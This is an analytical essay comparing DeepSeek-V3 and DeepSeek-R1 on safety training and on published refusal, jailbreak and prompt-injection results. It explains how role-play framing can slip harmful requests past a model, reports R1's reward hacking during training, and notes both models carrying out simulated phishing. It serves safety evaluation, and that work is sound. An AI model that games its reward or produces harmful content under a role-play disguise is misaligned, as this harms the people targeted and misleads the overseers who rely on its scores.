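V3 could have provided a usable signal about harm. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0%, or 89.5% when DeepSeek took a majority of six votes. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best single-vote score among the models DeepSeek compared, at 91.1%. But a model can recognise a bad answer and still write one when asked, so these scores are weak evidence of how often V3 itself refuses.

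### What DeepSeek rewarded in R1

*DeepSeek-R1* describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, using V3 to judge which answer in each pair was better. V3 first had to write its own answer to the prompt, then compare both candidates with it. It had to check them for mistakes and missing important information, and consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise. It could also give credit for creativity.

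DeepSeek's instructions to V3 define a helpful answer as one that correctly responds to the prompt or follows its instructions, and do not mention harm. A judge applying them literally to a dubious request would usually prefer a full answer to a polite refusal. But if V3's own answer was a refusal, it might have favoured the candidate that resembled it. Some of V3's tendency to refuse could have passed to R1 this way without DeepSeek intending it.

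DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It based the labels on guidelines that it has not published, and it does not say whether people or a model applied them. An appendix describes the data for both reward models as ranked responses, but the description of safe and unsafe labels is more specific and probably more accurate.

The helpfulness reward model scores only R1's final answer, which leaves R1 freer in how it reasons. The safety reward model also scores the reasoning trace, so R1 can lose reward for harmful material there even if its final answer is a refusal. DeepSeek assigns each general prompt to either helpfulness or safety, and only the matching reward model scores R1's responses to it.

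### The last 400 steps

R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used only reasoning problems for the first 1,300, then added general prompts and the two reward models for the last 400.

This order matters because R1 began the stage with whatever refusals it had learned from its supervised data. If each step used 32 questions, R1 then trained on 41,600 reasoning questions without any reward for safety. This stage is the part of R1's reinforcement learning most likely to have weakened its refusals, because the weights it produced carried over into the finished model. The penalty for drifting from a reference model would have offered only limited protection, because DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model in training.

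The last 400 steps could have reversed the earlier loss or added to it. DeepSeek doesn't report how many harmful requests R1 saw during them, but it publishes enough to estimate the number. At 32 questions a step, 400 steps make 12,800 draws from the pool of prompts. If DeepSeek drew from each category in proportion to its size, the draws would divide as follows.

| Category | Prompts listed | Estimated draws in 400 steps |
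|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 2,279 |
| Code | 17,000 | 1,490 |
| Science | 22,000 | 1,929 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 1,315 |
| General | 66,000 | 5,786 |
| Harmlessness prompts, if within General | 12,000 | 1,052 |

So R1 would have been trained on about 1,000 harmlessness prompts, or between two and three per step. That is fewer than one in ten of the harmlessness prompts DeepSeek had prepared. With 16 answers to each prompt, the safety model would have scored roughly 17,000 answers.

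The estimate rests on several assumptions, though none of them changes it much. DeepSeek reports using 32 questions and 16 answers in the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning and says the last stage kept most of the same settings, so these two probably carried over. It is unclear whether the 66,000 general prompts include the 12,000 harmlessness prompts, and if they don't, the estimate falls to 972. The code category may also leave out 8,000 bug-fixing problems mentioned in DeepSeek's text, and adding those as well lowers the estimate to 925.

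The assumption of proportional draws matters far more. If DeepSeek had used only general prompts in the last 400 steps, the number of harmlessness draws would have been between about 2,000 and 2,300. It could also have drawn harmlessness prompts more or less often than their share of the pool. The 400 steps allow at most 12,800 draws, just over one pass through the harmlessness set.

A thousand well-chosen harmlessness prompts could probably have changed R1's refusals noticeably, though that may seem like very little safety training for a model of this size. R1's large gain on AlpacaEval came in the same last stage, in which, under the same assumptions, it saw only about 4,700 helpfulness prompts.

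### Why DeepSeek stopped there

DeepSeek kept this part of the training short because training longer with the preference rewards led to reward hacking. It published a graph of this, in which the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls.

DeepSeek reports this problem for the helpfulness model but not for the safety model. DeepSeek used both reward models for the same 400 steps, so a fault in the helpfulness scores may have shortened R1's safety training too. DeepSeek could perhaps have continued with the safety rewards alone, although a model can exploit those as well. For example, it might learn to put a warning before a harmful answer if the safety model scored such answers too generously.

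The symptom DeepSeek shows is a loss of programming ability. That loss would be especially serious in a model whose main selling point is reasoning, whereas a developer training an ordinary chat model might have accepted more of it in exchange for better conversation. DeepSeek could therefore have given R1 less preference training than V3 to protect R1's reasoning. A safety gap that arose this way would result from DeepSeek's priorities and would provide little evidence about whether reasoning makes a model easier to jailbreak.

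### What is missing for V3

There is no matching estimate for V3. The V3 report doesn't describe any safety data, safety reward or refusal training, and it gives no results for how safely V3 answers. The word "safety" appears only as a RewardBench column heading. The report's discussion of limitations mainly covers the hardware needed to run the model and its output speed.

| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
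| Scorers for open-ended answers | A reward model made from V3, plus V3's votes | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| Data used to train the scorers | Preferences with reasoning, number not given | 66,000 pairs and 106,000 labelled responses |
| Written standard for harm | Not described | Guidelines exist but are unpublished |
| Harmlessness prompts | Not given | 12,000 |
| Steps with preference rewards | Not given | 400 |

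DeepSeek may still have used safety data that the V3 report doesn't mention. The report is mostly about architecture and training infrastructure, and it covers post-training briefly. DeepSeek lists coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering as examples of the prompts in V3's reinforcement learning, so the full set may well have included harmful requests.

Compute figures do little to show which model trained on more harmful requests. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU hours on all of V3's post-training and about 41,000 on training R1, using the same type of chip, so V3's reinforcement learning must have been fairly small. But R1's long traces take a lot of compute to generate, while refusals are short and take little, so V3 could have trained on several times as many harmful requests as R1 with a fraction of the compute.

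The missing number can change the conclusion drawn from the same measured gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that each doubling of harmlessness prompts lowers a model's unsafe rate by 3 points, and that R1 without its trace has an unsafe rate 10 points higher than V3's. If V3 was trained on 4,000 such prompts and R1 on 1,000, the difference in safety training would account for 6 of the 10 points, leaving 4 for everything else, including reasoning training. If V3 was trained on only 250, the difference would favour R1 by 6 points, leaving 16 for everything else to account for.

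### How scoring could change refusals without reasoning

V3 and R1 were trained on different numbers of prompts, but even with the same amount of safety training, they could have refused differently because of how DeepSeek scored their answers.

Role-play is probably the most important case. DeepSeek's helpfulness prompts for R1 include role-playing and creative writing, which are also common ways to disguise a jailbreak. Suppose one of these prompts asks R1 to play a hacker teaching an apprentice. Only the helpfulness model scores the answers, and DeepSeek trained it on judgments with no criterion for harm, so the most detailed and convincing lesson is likely to score highest. R1 would learn to stay in character even when the character's knowledge is dangerous. DeepSeek also trained V3 on role-playing prompts, but V3's reward model and written principles could have accounted for both harm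 and helpfulness in the same score, though whether they did is unknown.

Training of this kind could leave R1's refusals of plain harmful requests intact, because the safety reward model would score its responses to them. A study might then find that R1 refuses direct requests about as often as V3 but complies more often when a harmful request is framed as role-play. The same rewards could produce this pattern in a model that writes no reasoning trace, even though it would look as if R1's reasoning had led it to comply.

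The difficulty of the harmlessness prompts also matters, because GRPO uses only the relative scores within a group. For example, R1 might write 16 answers to a harmful request, half of them refusals that score 1 and half unsafe answers that score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the refusals have an advantage of +1 and the unsafe answers −1. R1 might also refuse an easy request all 16 times, with half of the refusals scoring 0.99 and half 0.98. The mean is then 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are again +1 and −1.

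When R1 already refuses a request, it learns to prefer one wording of the refusal over another just as strongly as it learns to refuse a request that sometimes fools it, but its safety barely changes. This assumes that no other reward varies within the group, and R1 was also rewarded for keeping to a single language. A thousand blunt requests that R1 already refused could therefore do less for its safety than a hundred disguised ones that sometimes fooled it. DeepSeek does not say whether the harmlessness prompts for either model included jailbreaks. If only V3's did, V3 would probably resist jailbreaks better for that reason alone.

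The safety model scores R1's reasoning traces, but V3 normally writes no trace, so its training has no equivalent. This scoring could make R1 safer by discouraging it from working out the details of a harmful plan. It could also make R1 less safe, because a model that loses reward for discussing a danger may learn to avoid the discussion that would have helped it recognize a trick in the prompt. Either effect would involve the trace but would result from DeepSeek's decision to score it. Another developer could train the same reasoning model to behave differently by scoring only its final answers.

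If R1 wrote a reasoning trace for nearly all of its harmlessness prompts during training, it might refuse less often with the trace switched off because it had little training on such prompts without one. A researcher could mistake this difference for evidence that reasoning about a request makes R1 safer.

The models may also differ because of the languages used in their reinforcement learning. All of R1's prompts were in Chinese or English, and DeepSeek doesn't say which languages V3's were in. A difference between the models in Thai, for example, would depend partly on how well each model's refusals generalized from the languages of its training prompts.

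### What the safety labels might cover

The label "unsafe" depends on the guidelines used to assign it, and some of R1's refusals suggest that DeepSeek's idea of safety may include politics. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) investigates R1's refusal to answer certain prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China. The researchers consider this a notable shift from the usual safeguards against harmful or offensive output.

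If DeepSeek's guidelines counted such answers as unsafe, some of the 106,000 labels and 12,000 harmlessness prompts would have been about politics. R1 would then have been trained less on weapons, fraud and the other subjects of most safety tests than the estimate of 1,000 prompts implies. The refusals could also come from the supervised data, so they don't show what the guidelines contain.

A test by Perplexity, an AI search company, allows a rough comparison of R1 with V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, Perplexity gave several models 1,000 prompts on frequently censored topics. R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive queries, V3 about 73%, and GPT-4o none. With 1,000 prompts per model, the 12-point difference between R1 and V3 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

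On this subject, R1 appears to refuse more often than V3. This counts against the idea that reasoning weakens refusals across the board, and fits better with the idea that a model refuses what its training data taught it to refuse. The evidence is not strong, because the article gives the results second-hand and an unspecified mix of people and AI models judged the answers. If Perplexity used DeepSeek's online service, some of the censorship could also have come from DeepSeek's external filter.

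### How similar the two pipelines may have been

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek built R1's preference training on V3's pipeline and kept a similar distribution of preference pairs and training prompts. R1's prompts included harmlessness prompts, so V3's probably did too. That account is better evidence of safety training in V3 than anything in the V3 report.

But a similar distribution of prompts does not imply a similar amount of safety training. If 8% of the prompts concerned harmlessness for both models, and DeepSeek used preference rewards for 2,000 steps with V3 but 400 with R1, V3 would have trained on five times as many harmful requests, assuming the same number of questions per step. The statement also doesn't specify how DeepSeek labelled V3's answers or whether a single score combined harm with helpfulness.

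The statement that R1 used preference pairs and training prompts similar to V3's may not fully cover the safety data either. R1's helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs, but its safety reward model was trained on single labelled responses, so only the part about training prompts clearly applies to harmlessness. The statement therefore makes it more likely that V3 and R1 were trained on similar subjects, but it is much weaker evidence that they were rewarded similarly for refusing.

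## Measured differences in refusal and jailbreak resistance

Five research teams, including DeepSeek's own, have given harmful prompts to both V3 and R1, and a sixth has tested V3-0324 and R1-0528. R1 was less safe than V3 in most of these comparisons. But it was safer on one test of 5,694 prompts, and two of the teams found R1 harder to jailbreak.

### How the teams tested the models

DeepSeek reports its own results in the safety appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. The company wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as unsafe, safe or a rejection. A safe response engages with the question and warns about the risk, while a rejection declines to answer. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample of responses. For a separate jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined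 the same questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4o as the judge in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, but took their prompts from public tests. The largest is AIR-Bench, an English-language set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. They added 377 requests for help with cyberattacks and 500 tasks that test whether a model will misuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs. They also used 810 jailbreak prompts from WildGuard and 251 prompt injections, which are meant to override a model's original instructions.

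Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 direct test cases in both Chinese and English, based on a Chinese government standard for AI services. They also prepared 1,000 jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the responses. People checked a sample of the direct responses and all of V3's and R1's responses to the jailbreaks.

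Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, used the same standard but tested only in Chinese. They measured how often each model refused risky questions and how well it identified risky content in multiple-choice questions. They don't name the judge or give the number of questions, but their reported percentages are consistent with 463 risky questions and 1,567 multiple-choice questions.

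Marjanović and colleagues used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and judged the responses with Llama-Guard, a classifier from Meta. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks that R1 had written. The later pair appears in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), for which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used 120 direct prompts and 96 jailbreaks. The team scored responses with StrongREJECT, a published rubric based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

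The table below gives the main results as unsafe rates, so a positive gap means the reasoning model was less safe. For tests where Zhou and colleagues report safety rates, the table shows 100 minus that rate. The direct results from Ying and colleagues are plain averages over the four categories they scored. They left out a fifth because judging it takes expert knowledge.

| Source and test | Prompts | V3 (%) | R1 (%) | Gap (points) |
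|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct requests** | | | | |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, in-house test | 1,120 | 17.6 | 25.2 | +7.6 |
| Marjanović and colleagues, HarmBench | 200 | 18.0 | 30.0 | +12.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 61.2 | 48.4 | −12.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues, cyberattacks | 377 | 85.4 | 92.6 | +7.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues, code interpreter | 500 | 17.8 | 50.4 | +32.6 |
| Ying and colleagues, Chinese | 3,100 | 9.3 | 22.5 | +13.2 |
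| Ying and colleagues, English | 3,100 | 12.9 | 62.2 | +49.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chinese | 463 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| *FlagEval Findings Report*, later pair | 120 | 30.8 | 30.0 | −0.8 |
| **Jailbreaks and injections** | | | | |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, in-house test | 2,232 templates | 36.4 | 85.9 | +49.5 |
| Marjanović and colleagues, HarmBench | 200 | 66.0 | 72.5 | +6.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, WildGuard | 810 | 84.6 | 73.9 | −10.6 |
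| Zhou and colleagues, prompt injection | 251 | 34.3 | 40.2 | +6.0 |
| Ying and colleagues, both languages | 1,000 | often 95–100 | typically 80–95 | R1 lower |
| *FlagEval Findings Report*, later pair | 96 | 66.7 | 39.6 | −27.1 |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. If two models have unsafe rates p and q on n prompts each, the standard error of the gap is roughly

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n]

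A gap smaller than about two standard errors is weak evidence of a real difference. The standard error formula treats the two sets of responses as independent, but both models answered the same prompts, so the true standard error is probably a little smaller.

R1's lead on WildGuard is more than five standard errors, with a standard error of 2.0 points, and its lead on AIR-Bench is about fourteen standard errors. DeepSeek's 7.6-point gap in V3's favor is more than four. Chance therefore can't explain why R1 does better than V3 on some tests and worse on others. It could explain R1's slightly worse results on prompt injection and on the jailbreaks that Marjanović and colleagues used, since both gaps are about 1.4 standard errors.

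Zhou and colleagues report inconsistent results for R1 on WildGuard. Their main result is an unsafe rate of 73.9%, but the safety rate they give when comparing R1's answers with its traces implies an unsafe rate of 66.8%. Both figures are higher than V3's unsafe rate.

### Direct requests

In DeepSeek's evaluation, R1 gave more unsafe responses than V3, mostly to questions about crime and harmful behaviour. The published percentages are consistent with 320 questions on discrimination, 440 on crime, 200 on harmful behaviour such as violence or invasion of privacy, and 160 on ethics. On those counts, R1 gave 282 unsafe responses and V3 gave 197. Crime accounts for 51 of the 85 extra responses and harmful behaviour for 30. On discrimination, R1 gave two fewer unsafe responses than V3.

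The difference in the HarmBench results from Marjanović and colleagues is even more concentrated. R1 gave 60 harmful responses and V3 gave 36. Half of that difference came from 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. R1 answered 13 of these harmfully and V3 answered one. On the other 172 requests, the harmful response rates were 27.3% for R1 and 20.3% for V3, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors. R1 seems to have been much more likely than V3 to give harmful responses about chemistry and biology, but the evidence of a general difference is weak.

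The FlagEval team found no such contrast between the later models. On its 20 prompts about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, V3-0324 failed on 45% and R1-0528 on 40%. Both models failed on 75% of the cybercrime prompts and 35% of the misinformation prompts. The prompts differed from HarmBench's, so it is unclear whether the original gap had closed or depended on the particular requests.

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench and found unsafe rates of 33% for V3 and 65% for R1 without its external filter. That gap is nearly three times the one Marjanović and colleagues found. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result largely to copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics. Marjanović and colleagues left out copyright requests. Most of the gap DeepSeek found also disappears when the judge does not see R1's reasoning trace.

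On five other public tests in DeepSeek's comparison, the two models' scores differed by at most 2.2 points. R1 had the higher safety score on Simple Safety Tests, at 97.5% against 95.3%, and V3 scored slightly higher on the other four. Nearly all the scores were above 95%, which suggests that the tests were too easy to separate the models.

AIR-Bench was not easy for either model, and R1 was clearly safer on it. R1 doesn't seem to have done this by refusing everything that sounds dangerous. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models 250 harmless prompts, many of which resembled harmful ones, V3 fully answered 98% and R1 96%. R1 did worse than V3 in their cybersecurity tests, especially the one with the code interpreter. In the part of that test about social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), R1's safety rate was more than 50 points below V3's. In 200 simulated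 phishing conversations, both models carried out the attack every time.

An unsafe rate counts failures but doesn't measure how bad they are. Zhou and colleagues used two reward models to score how helpful V3's and R1's responses were on AIR-Bench prompts where both had responded unsafely. R1's responses scored higher. Llama 3.3 rated R1's phishing skill at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17. R1 may therefore have done more harm per failure even on AIR-Bench, where it failed less often.

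Zhang and colleagues found that R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions in Chinese and V3 refused 59.8%, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Their figures imply that V3 gave two harmful answers and R1 gave none. However, they seem to have defined harm narrowly, because R1's harm rate was zero even though one of their printed examples shows both models giving advice on achieving age discrimination through company culture. The refusal rates are probably more informative than the harm rates.

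R1 answered 71.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 84.2% for V3. Part of the difference seems to come from the format. When asked whether someone's claim about a disputed reef amounted to inciting separatism, R1 set out the Chinese government's position without choosing an option. Its accuracy was especially low on questions about violations of official values (64.9%, compared with 92.0% for V3), which are the questions most likely to prompt such statements. A model that responds this way may appear unable to recognise a risk that it has reacted to.

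V3 and R1 scored nearly the same on DeepSeek's multilingual safety test, earning 75.3% and 74.2% of the possible points. The test covered 50 languages. DeepSeek translated all of its questions into some of them and only a sample into the others, which gave 9,330 questions. A safe response earned 5 points, a rejection 4 and an unsafe response none.

This scoring rule differs from a plain unsafe rate, so it is worth applying it to the original test in Chinese and English. There, 74.3% of V3's responses were safe and 8.1% were rejections, while R1's shares were 69.2% and 5.6%. A rejection is worth four-fifths of a safe response, so the scores are

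V3: 74.3 + 0.8 × 8.1 = 80.8

R1: 69.2 + 0.8 × 5.6 = 73.7

The scoring rule did not remove the gap, which is still 7.1 points. Adding more languages lowered V3's score by 5.5 points and raised R1's by half a point, so the near-tie seems to be mainly due to V3 being less safe in other languages. V3's refusals may have generalised less well across languages than R1's.

### Jailbreaks

In every test of the original V3 and R1, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was high, at roughly 73% to 95%. V3's rate varied far more, from 36% in DeepSeek's test to nearly 100% in some categories of the test by Ying and colleagues. Whether R1 looks better or worse than V3 therefore depends mainly on V3's rate in a given test.

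DeepSeek's figure for V3 is unusual because V3 failed at least 66% of the time in the three other jailbreak tests of the original pair. Even in DeepSeek's test, only 8.9% of V3's responses were outright rejections. Another 54.7% were "safe" responses, which engage with the question but warn about the risk. A stricter judge might have marked some of these as unsafe. V3 would also have had an advantage if its safety training had included jailbreaks similar to the test's templates, which is possible because DeepSeek produced both the model and the templates.

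DeepSeek doesn't say whether GPT-4o was given R1's reasoning traces in the in-house tests that produced R1's 85.9% figure. If it was, some of the unsafe labels may refer to material in the trace rather than in the final answer.

Very strong attacks can hide differences between models. The jailbreaks in the test by Marjanović and colleagues raised the unsafe rate of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, from 0.5% to 73.0%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 13.5% to 76.0%. All four models ended up between 66% and 76%, although their rates on direct requests had differed by almost 30 points. R1's unsafe rate was 12 points higher than V3's on direct requests, but only 6.5 points higher under the jailbreaks.

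Ying and colleagues found that R1 was less safe than V3 in every category of direct question, in both Chinese and English. Neither model resisted jailbreaks well, but R1 generally did better than V3. Under jailbreaks, V3's unsafe rate reached 95% to 100% in many categories, while R1's was typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English.

The later pair, V3-0324 and R1-0528, shows the clearest advantage for a reasoning model. They failed on nearly the same number of direct prompts (37 and 36 of 120), but 64 of the 96 jailbreaks succeeded against V3-0324 and only 38 against R1-0528. The same report covers DeepSeek-V3.1, a successor whose thinking mode users can turn on and off. V3.1 failed on 34.4% of the jailbreaks with thinking off and 25.0% with it on. The difference is nine prompts, or about 1.4 standard errors, which is only weak evidence that the reasoning trace helped.

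V3.1's results are also a reason not to credit R1-0528's advantage to its traces. Without producing a trace, V3.1 failed about half as often as V3-0324. Some change in DeepSeek's training cut the failure rate by 32 points, more than the gap between V3-0324 and R1-0528. V3.1 also had reasoning training, so this does not show which part of the training was responsible.

Models from other companies do not follow one pattern either. In *FlagEval Findings Report*, turning thinking on lowered the jailbreak rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75.0% to 33.3%, but raised that of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 56.2% to 63.5%. On direct prompts, both models became less safe with thinking on. That report describes the overall effect of thinking on safety as mixed.

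### The 100% figure

The most widely quoted result about R1's safety came from a test that did not include V3. Cisco, a US technology company, and University of Pennsylvania researchers ran an automated jailbreak search on 50 random HarmBench requests, and it succeeded against R1 on all 50. Fortune (2025) repeated this 100% success rate and contrasted it with 26% for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model.

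A 100% success rate sounds as if R1 complied with everything it was asked. In fact Cisco measured the share of requests for which its search found a jailbreak, and a search can make several attempts. Repeated attempts greatly reduce the difference between two weak models. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance of success as in DeepSeek's jailbreak test and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then

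V3: 1 − (1 − 0.364)⁵ = 90%

R1: 1 − (1 − 0.859)⁵ = nearly 100%

If attempts were independent, a gap of almost 50 points on one attempt would shrink to about 10 points on five. Real attempts are not fully independent, and this calculation does not show how many Cisco made, but it is quite possible that V3 would also have scored close to 100% in Cisco's test. Cisco also ran the models at temperature zero, which is outside the range DeepSeek recommends for R1.

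### Why the direction changes

The mix of harms tested partly explains why results differ between tests. In DeepSeek's in-house test, R1's disadvantage was 15.0 points for harmful behaviour and 11.6 for crime, but almost nothing for discrimination, so a test with more questions about discrimination would have shown a smaller gap. This can't explain all of the variation. An overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates, so no reweighting of DeepSeek's four categories could give R1 an advantage of more than 0.6 points, whereas its advantage on AIR-Bench was 12.8. The gap within a category also varies between tests. Ying and colleagues found R1 less safe than V3 on discrimination, by 13 points in Chinese and 33 in English.

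In that same test, R1's unsafe rate was higher than V3's by 13 points in Chinese and 49 in English. V3's unsafe rate was only 3.6 points higher in English than in Chinese, while R1's was 39.8 points higher. But R1 was safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, which is also in English, so language alone doesn't determine which model is safer. In Chinese, two teams working from the same government standard disagreed about which model was more cautious, although one measured unsafe responses and the other measured refusals.

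Political censorship may make R1 look safer in Chinese. NIST, the US standards institute, calls R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it has tested. Tests based on the Chinese standard include political content, so a refusal to discuss politics can count as safe behaviour. The results from Zhang and colleagues imply that R1 refused 36 more questions than V3, 20 about violations of official values and 16 about discrimination, so political censorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

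The mix of attacks seems to be the most promising explanation for the spread in V3's jailbreak results. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports how often DeepSeek's chat model refused under 15 families of jailbreak. The average was 72%, but the rate was 25% for one family and 100% for another, so a test built from a few families could make the same model look either very weak or almost immune. Variation this large could easily account for the spread, although the paper does not state which version of the chat model it covers and gives no matching results for R1.

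The chat model refused only 32.5% of role-play jailbreaks, so a weakness for role-play evidently doesn't require R1's helpfulness rewards.

Measured jailbreak resistance can vary widely with the choice of attacks and scoring, even for a single model. R1-0528 failed on 39.6% of the jailbreaks in the FlagEval test, and it complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests in a NIST test that used a common jailbreaking technique. NIST described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, but its evaluation did not include the original V3.

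The choice of judge can change results just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. One group of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when the researchers judged responses by searching for keywords, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged them using the StrongREJECT rubric. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

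DeepSeek and Zhou and colleagues both used GPT-4o as the judge but found gaps in opposite directions, so the choice of judge model can't fully explain their disagreement over R1. They also gave it different instructions. On AIR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the malicious request. DeepSeek asked whether responses met ethical and safety standards, with separate instructions for different kinds of question and different ones again for the jailbreak test. A response with a warning and a little general information could pass under one set of instructions and fail under the other. This would affect the gap if V3 and R1 gave such responses at different rates, which seems likely because R1 tends to provide much more detail.

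Where the models ran could also affect the results. DeepSeek's online service has an external filter that can withdraw unsafe responses, while a copy of the weights hosted by another company has no filter unless that company adds one. Testing V3 through DeepSeek's service and R1 elsewhere would make R1 look worse for reasons unrelated to either model. The FlagEval team used both DeepSeek's service and other providers, because V3.1 had by then replaced the older models on DeepSeek's service. The team doesn't say which model ran where, so hosting may have contributed to the 27-point jailbreak gap. Neither Ying and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues say where they ran the models. NIST avoided the problem by running the weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

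### Claims about the cause

Several of the teams that measured the gap also proposed a cause. Ying and colleagues make the most specific claim, that R1 is less safe because it exposes its chain of thought. As evidence, they cite an average gap of 31.25 points between R1 and V3 on direct questions across the two languages.

R1 did worse than V3 in the direct test, which put fixed questions to both models. Nobody in that test read R1's visible reasoning to see why it hesitated and then rewrote the prompt, as an attacker could. In the jailbreak test, which was adversarial, R1 generally did better than V3. These results would be odd if visible reasoning gave attackers an important advantage.

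As further evidence, Ying and colleagues cite QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its average unsafe rate on their direct questions was 26.6%, higher than that of any of the four chat models they tested alongside it. But QwQ-32B differs from those models in much more than its reasoning, so it adds little to the case. Ying and colleagues also write that reasoning models had markedly higher rates than standard ones under jailbreaks, but V3, which they classify as a standard model, generally had higher rates than R1.

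The weaker claim that writing a trace makes R1 less safe, whether or not anyone reads it, is more plausible. The difference between languages offers some support. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 usually wrote traces of 500 to 700 tokens for questions about cultural values in English, but often wrote none when the questions were in Chinese. If R1 also skipped its trace on many of the harmful questions in Chinese, the smaller gap in Chinese would be close to the gap between V3 and R1 without a trace. In that case, up to 36 points of the 49-point gap in English could come from writing a trace.

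This is the best argument in these comparisons that traces have a harmful effect, but it is still weak. Harmful requests may prompt R1 to reason in Chinese even where questions about culture do not, and Ying and colleagues don't report how often it wrote a trace. R1 may also have had more safety training in Chinese than in English, which would produce the same pattern even if traces had no effect. DeepSeek does not report how the training was split between the two languages.

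Cisco suggests that reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation may have compromised R1's safety. Its test did not include a version of the model without these features, so the test could not show that they had this effect. Distillation, as Cisco describes it, makes smaller models from R1, so it cannot have affected R1 itself. The 26% result for o1-preview suggests that a reasoning model need not be as vulnerable as R1, though OpenAI's external safeguards may have contributed to that score.

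DeepSeek concludes from its jailbreak test that two reasoning models, R1 and OpenAI's o1, rely more heavily on external risk control than other models do. But in the test without DeepSeek's filter, o1 had the lowest unsafe rate, at 12.1%, and R1 had the highest. DeepSeek could not switch off whatever filter OpenAI applies, so it could not measure how much o1 relied on one.

A more cautious explanation is that R1 received little safety training. Marjanović and colleagues consider R1's failures unsurprising for this reason, though they add that the gap between R1 and V3 raises questions about reasoning training. They describe V3 as R1's "base counterpart", but DeepSeek did not build R1 on V3, so R1 could not have lost refusals that V3 had learned. Zhou and colleagues also suspect insufficient safety training. This fits the estimate that R1 saw only about 1,000 harmlessness prompts in reinforcement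 learning, but the number for V3 is unknown. Less safety training should also make R1 worse on nearly every benchmark, but it did better than V3 on AIR-Bench and WildGuard.

Perhaps reasoning makes R1 more likely to work on a plainly harmful request but also better at recognising a disguised one. Zhou and colleagues did find cases in which R1 recognised a hazard in its trace and then gave a fairly safe answer. If both effects were strong, R1 should do worse than V3 on direct requests and better under jailbreaks, which is what Ying and colleagues found. The results for the later pair fit in part, because the two models tied on direct requests and R1-0528 did much better under jailbreaks. DeepSeek's results do not fit, because R1 did worse on both, by a far larger margin under jailbreaks. The AIR-Bench results do not fit either, because R1 was safer on direct requests.

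Zhou and colleagues' claim that stronger reasoning makes unsafe answers more harmful has better support. They compared only prompts on which both models had failed, so differences in refusal rates could not distort the result. But helpfulness training could also explain it. R1's answers to everyday requests improved greatly in the stage that rewarded helpfulness, and a model that had learned to write fuller, better organised answers would probably also write more useful harmful ones, with or without a reasoning trace.

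## How scoring and external filters change the measured gap

The gap between V3 and R1 can be large or close to zero on the same prompts, depending on which text the judge scores and whether a filter can withdraw an answer. DeepSeek's HarmBench results show both effects.

### The HarmBench split

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three HarmBench safety scores without the company's filter. V3 scored 67.0%. R1 scored 58.0% when the judge saw only its final answer, and 35.0% when the judge also saw its reasoning trace. The unsafe rates are therefore 33%, 42% and 65%, and the gap splits into two parts:

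U(R1, trace and answer) − U(V3) = [U(R1, answer) − U(V3)] + [U(R1, trace and answer) − U(R1, answer)]

65 − 33 = (42 − 33) + (65 − 42)

32 = 9 + 23

The models' answers account for 9 points of the 32-point gap, and the other 23 come from scoring text that V3 never writes. A comparison that scores the same part of each model's response should therefore use the 9-point figure.

This split doesn't separate the effect of answer-time reasoning from the effect of the weights, because R1 wrote a trace in both of its rows and DeepSeek hid it from the judge in only one. The hidden trace could still have influenced the answer, so the 9 points may include an effect of reasoning, and the 23 points don't measure what would happen if R1 stopped reasoning.

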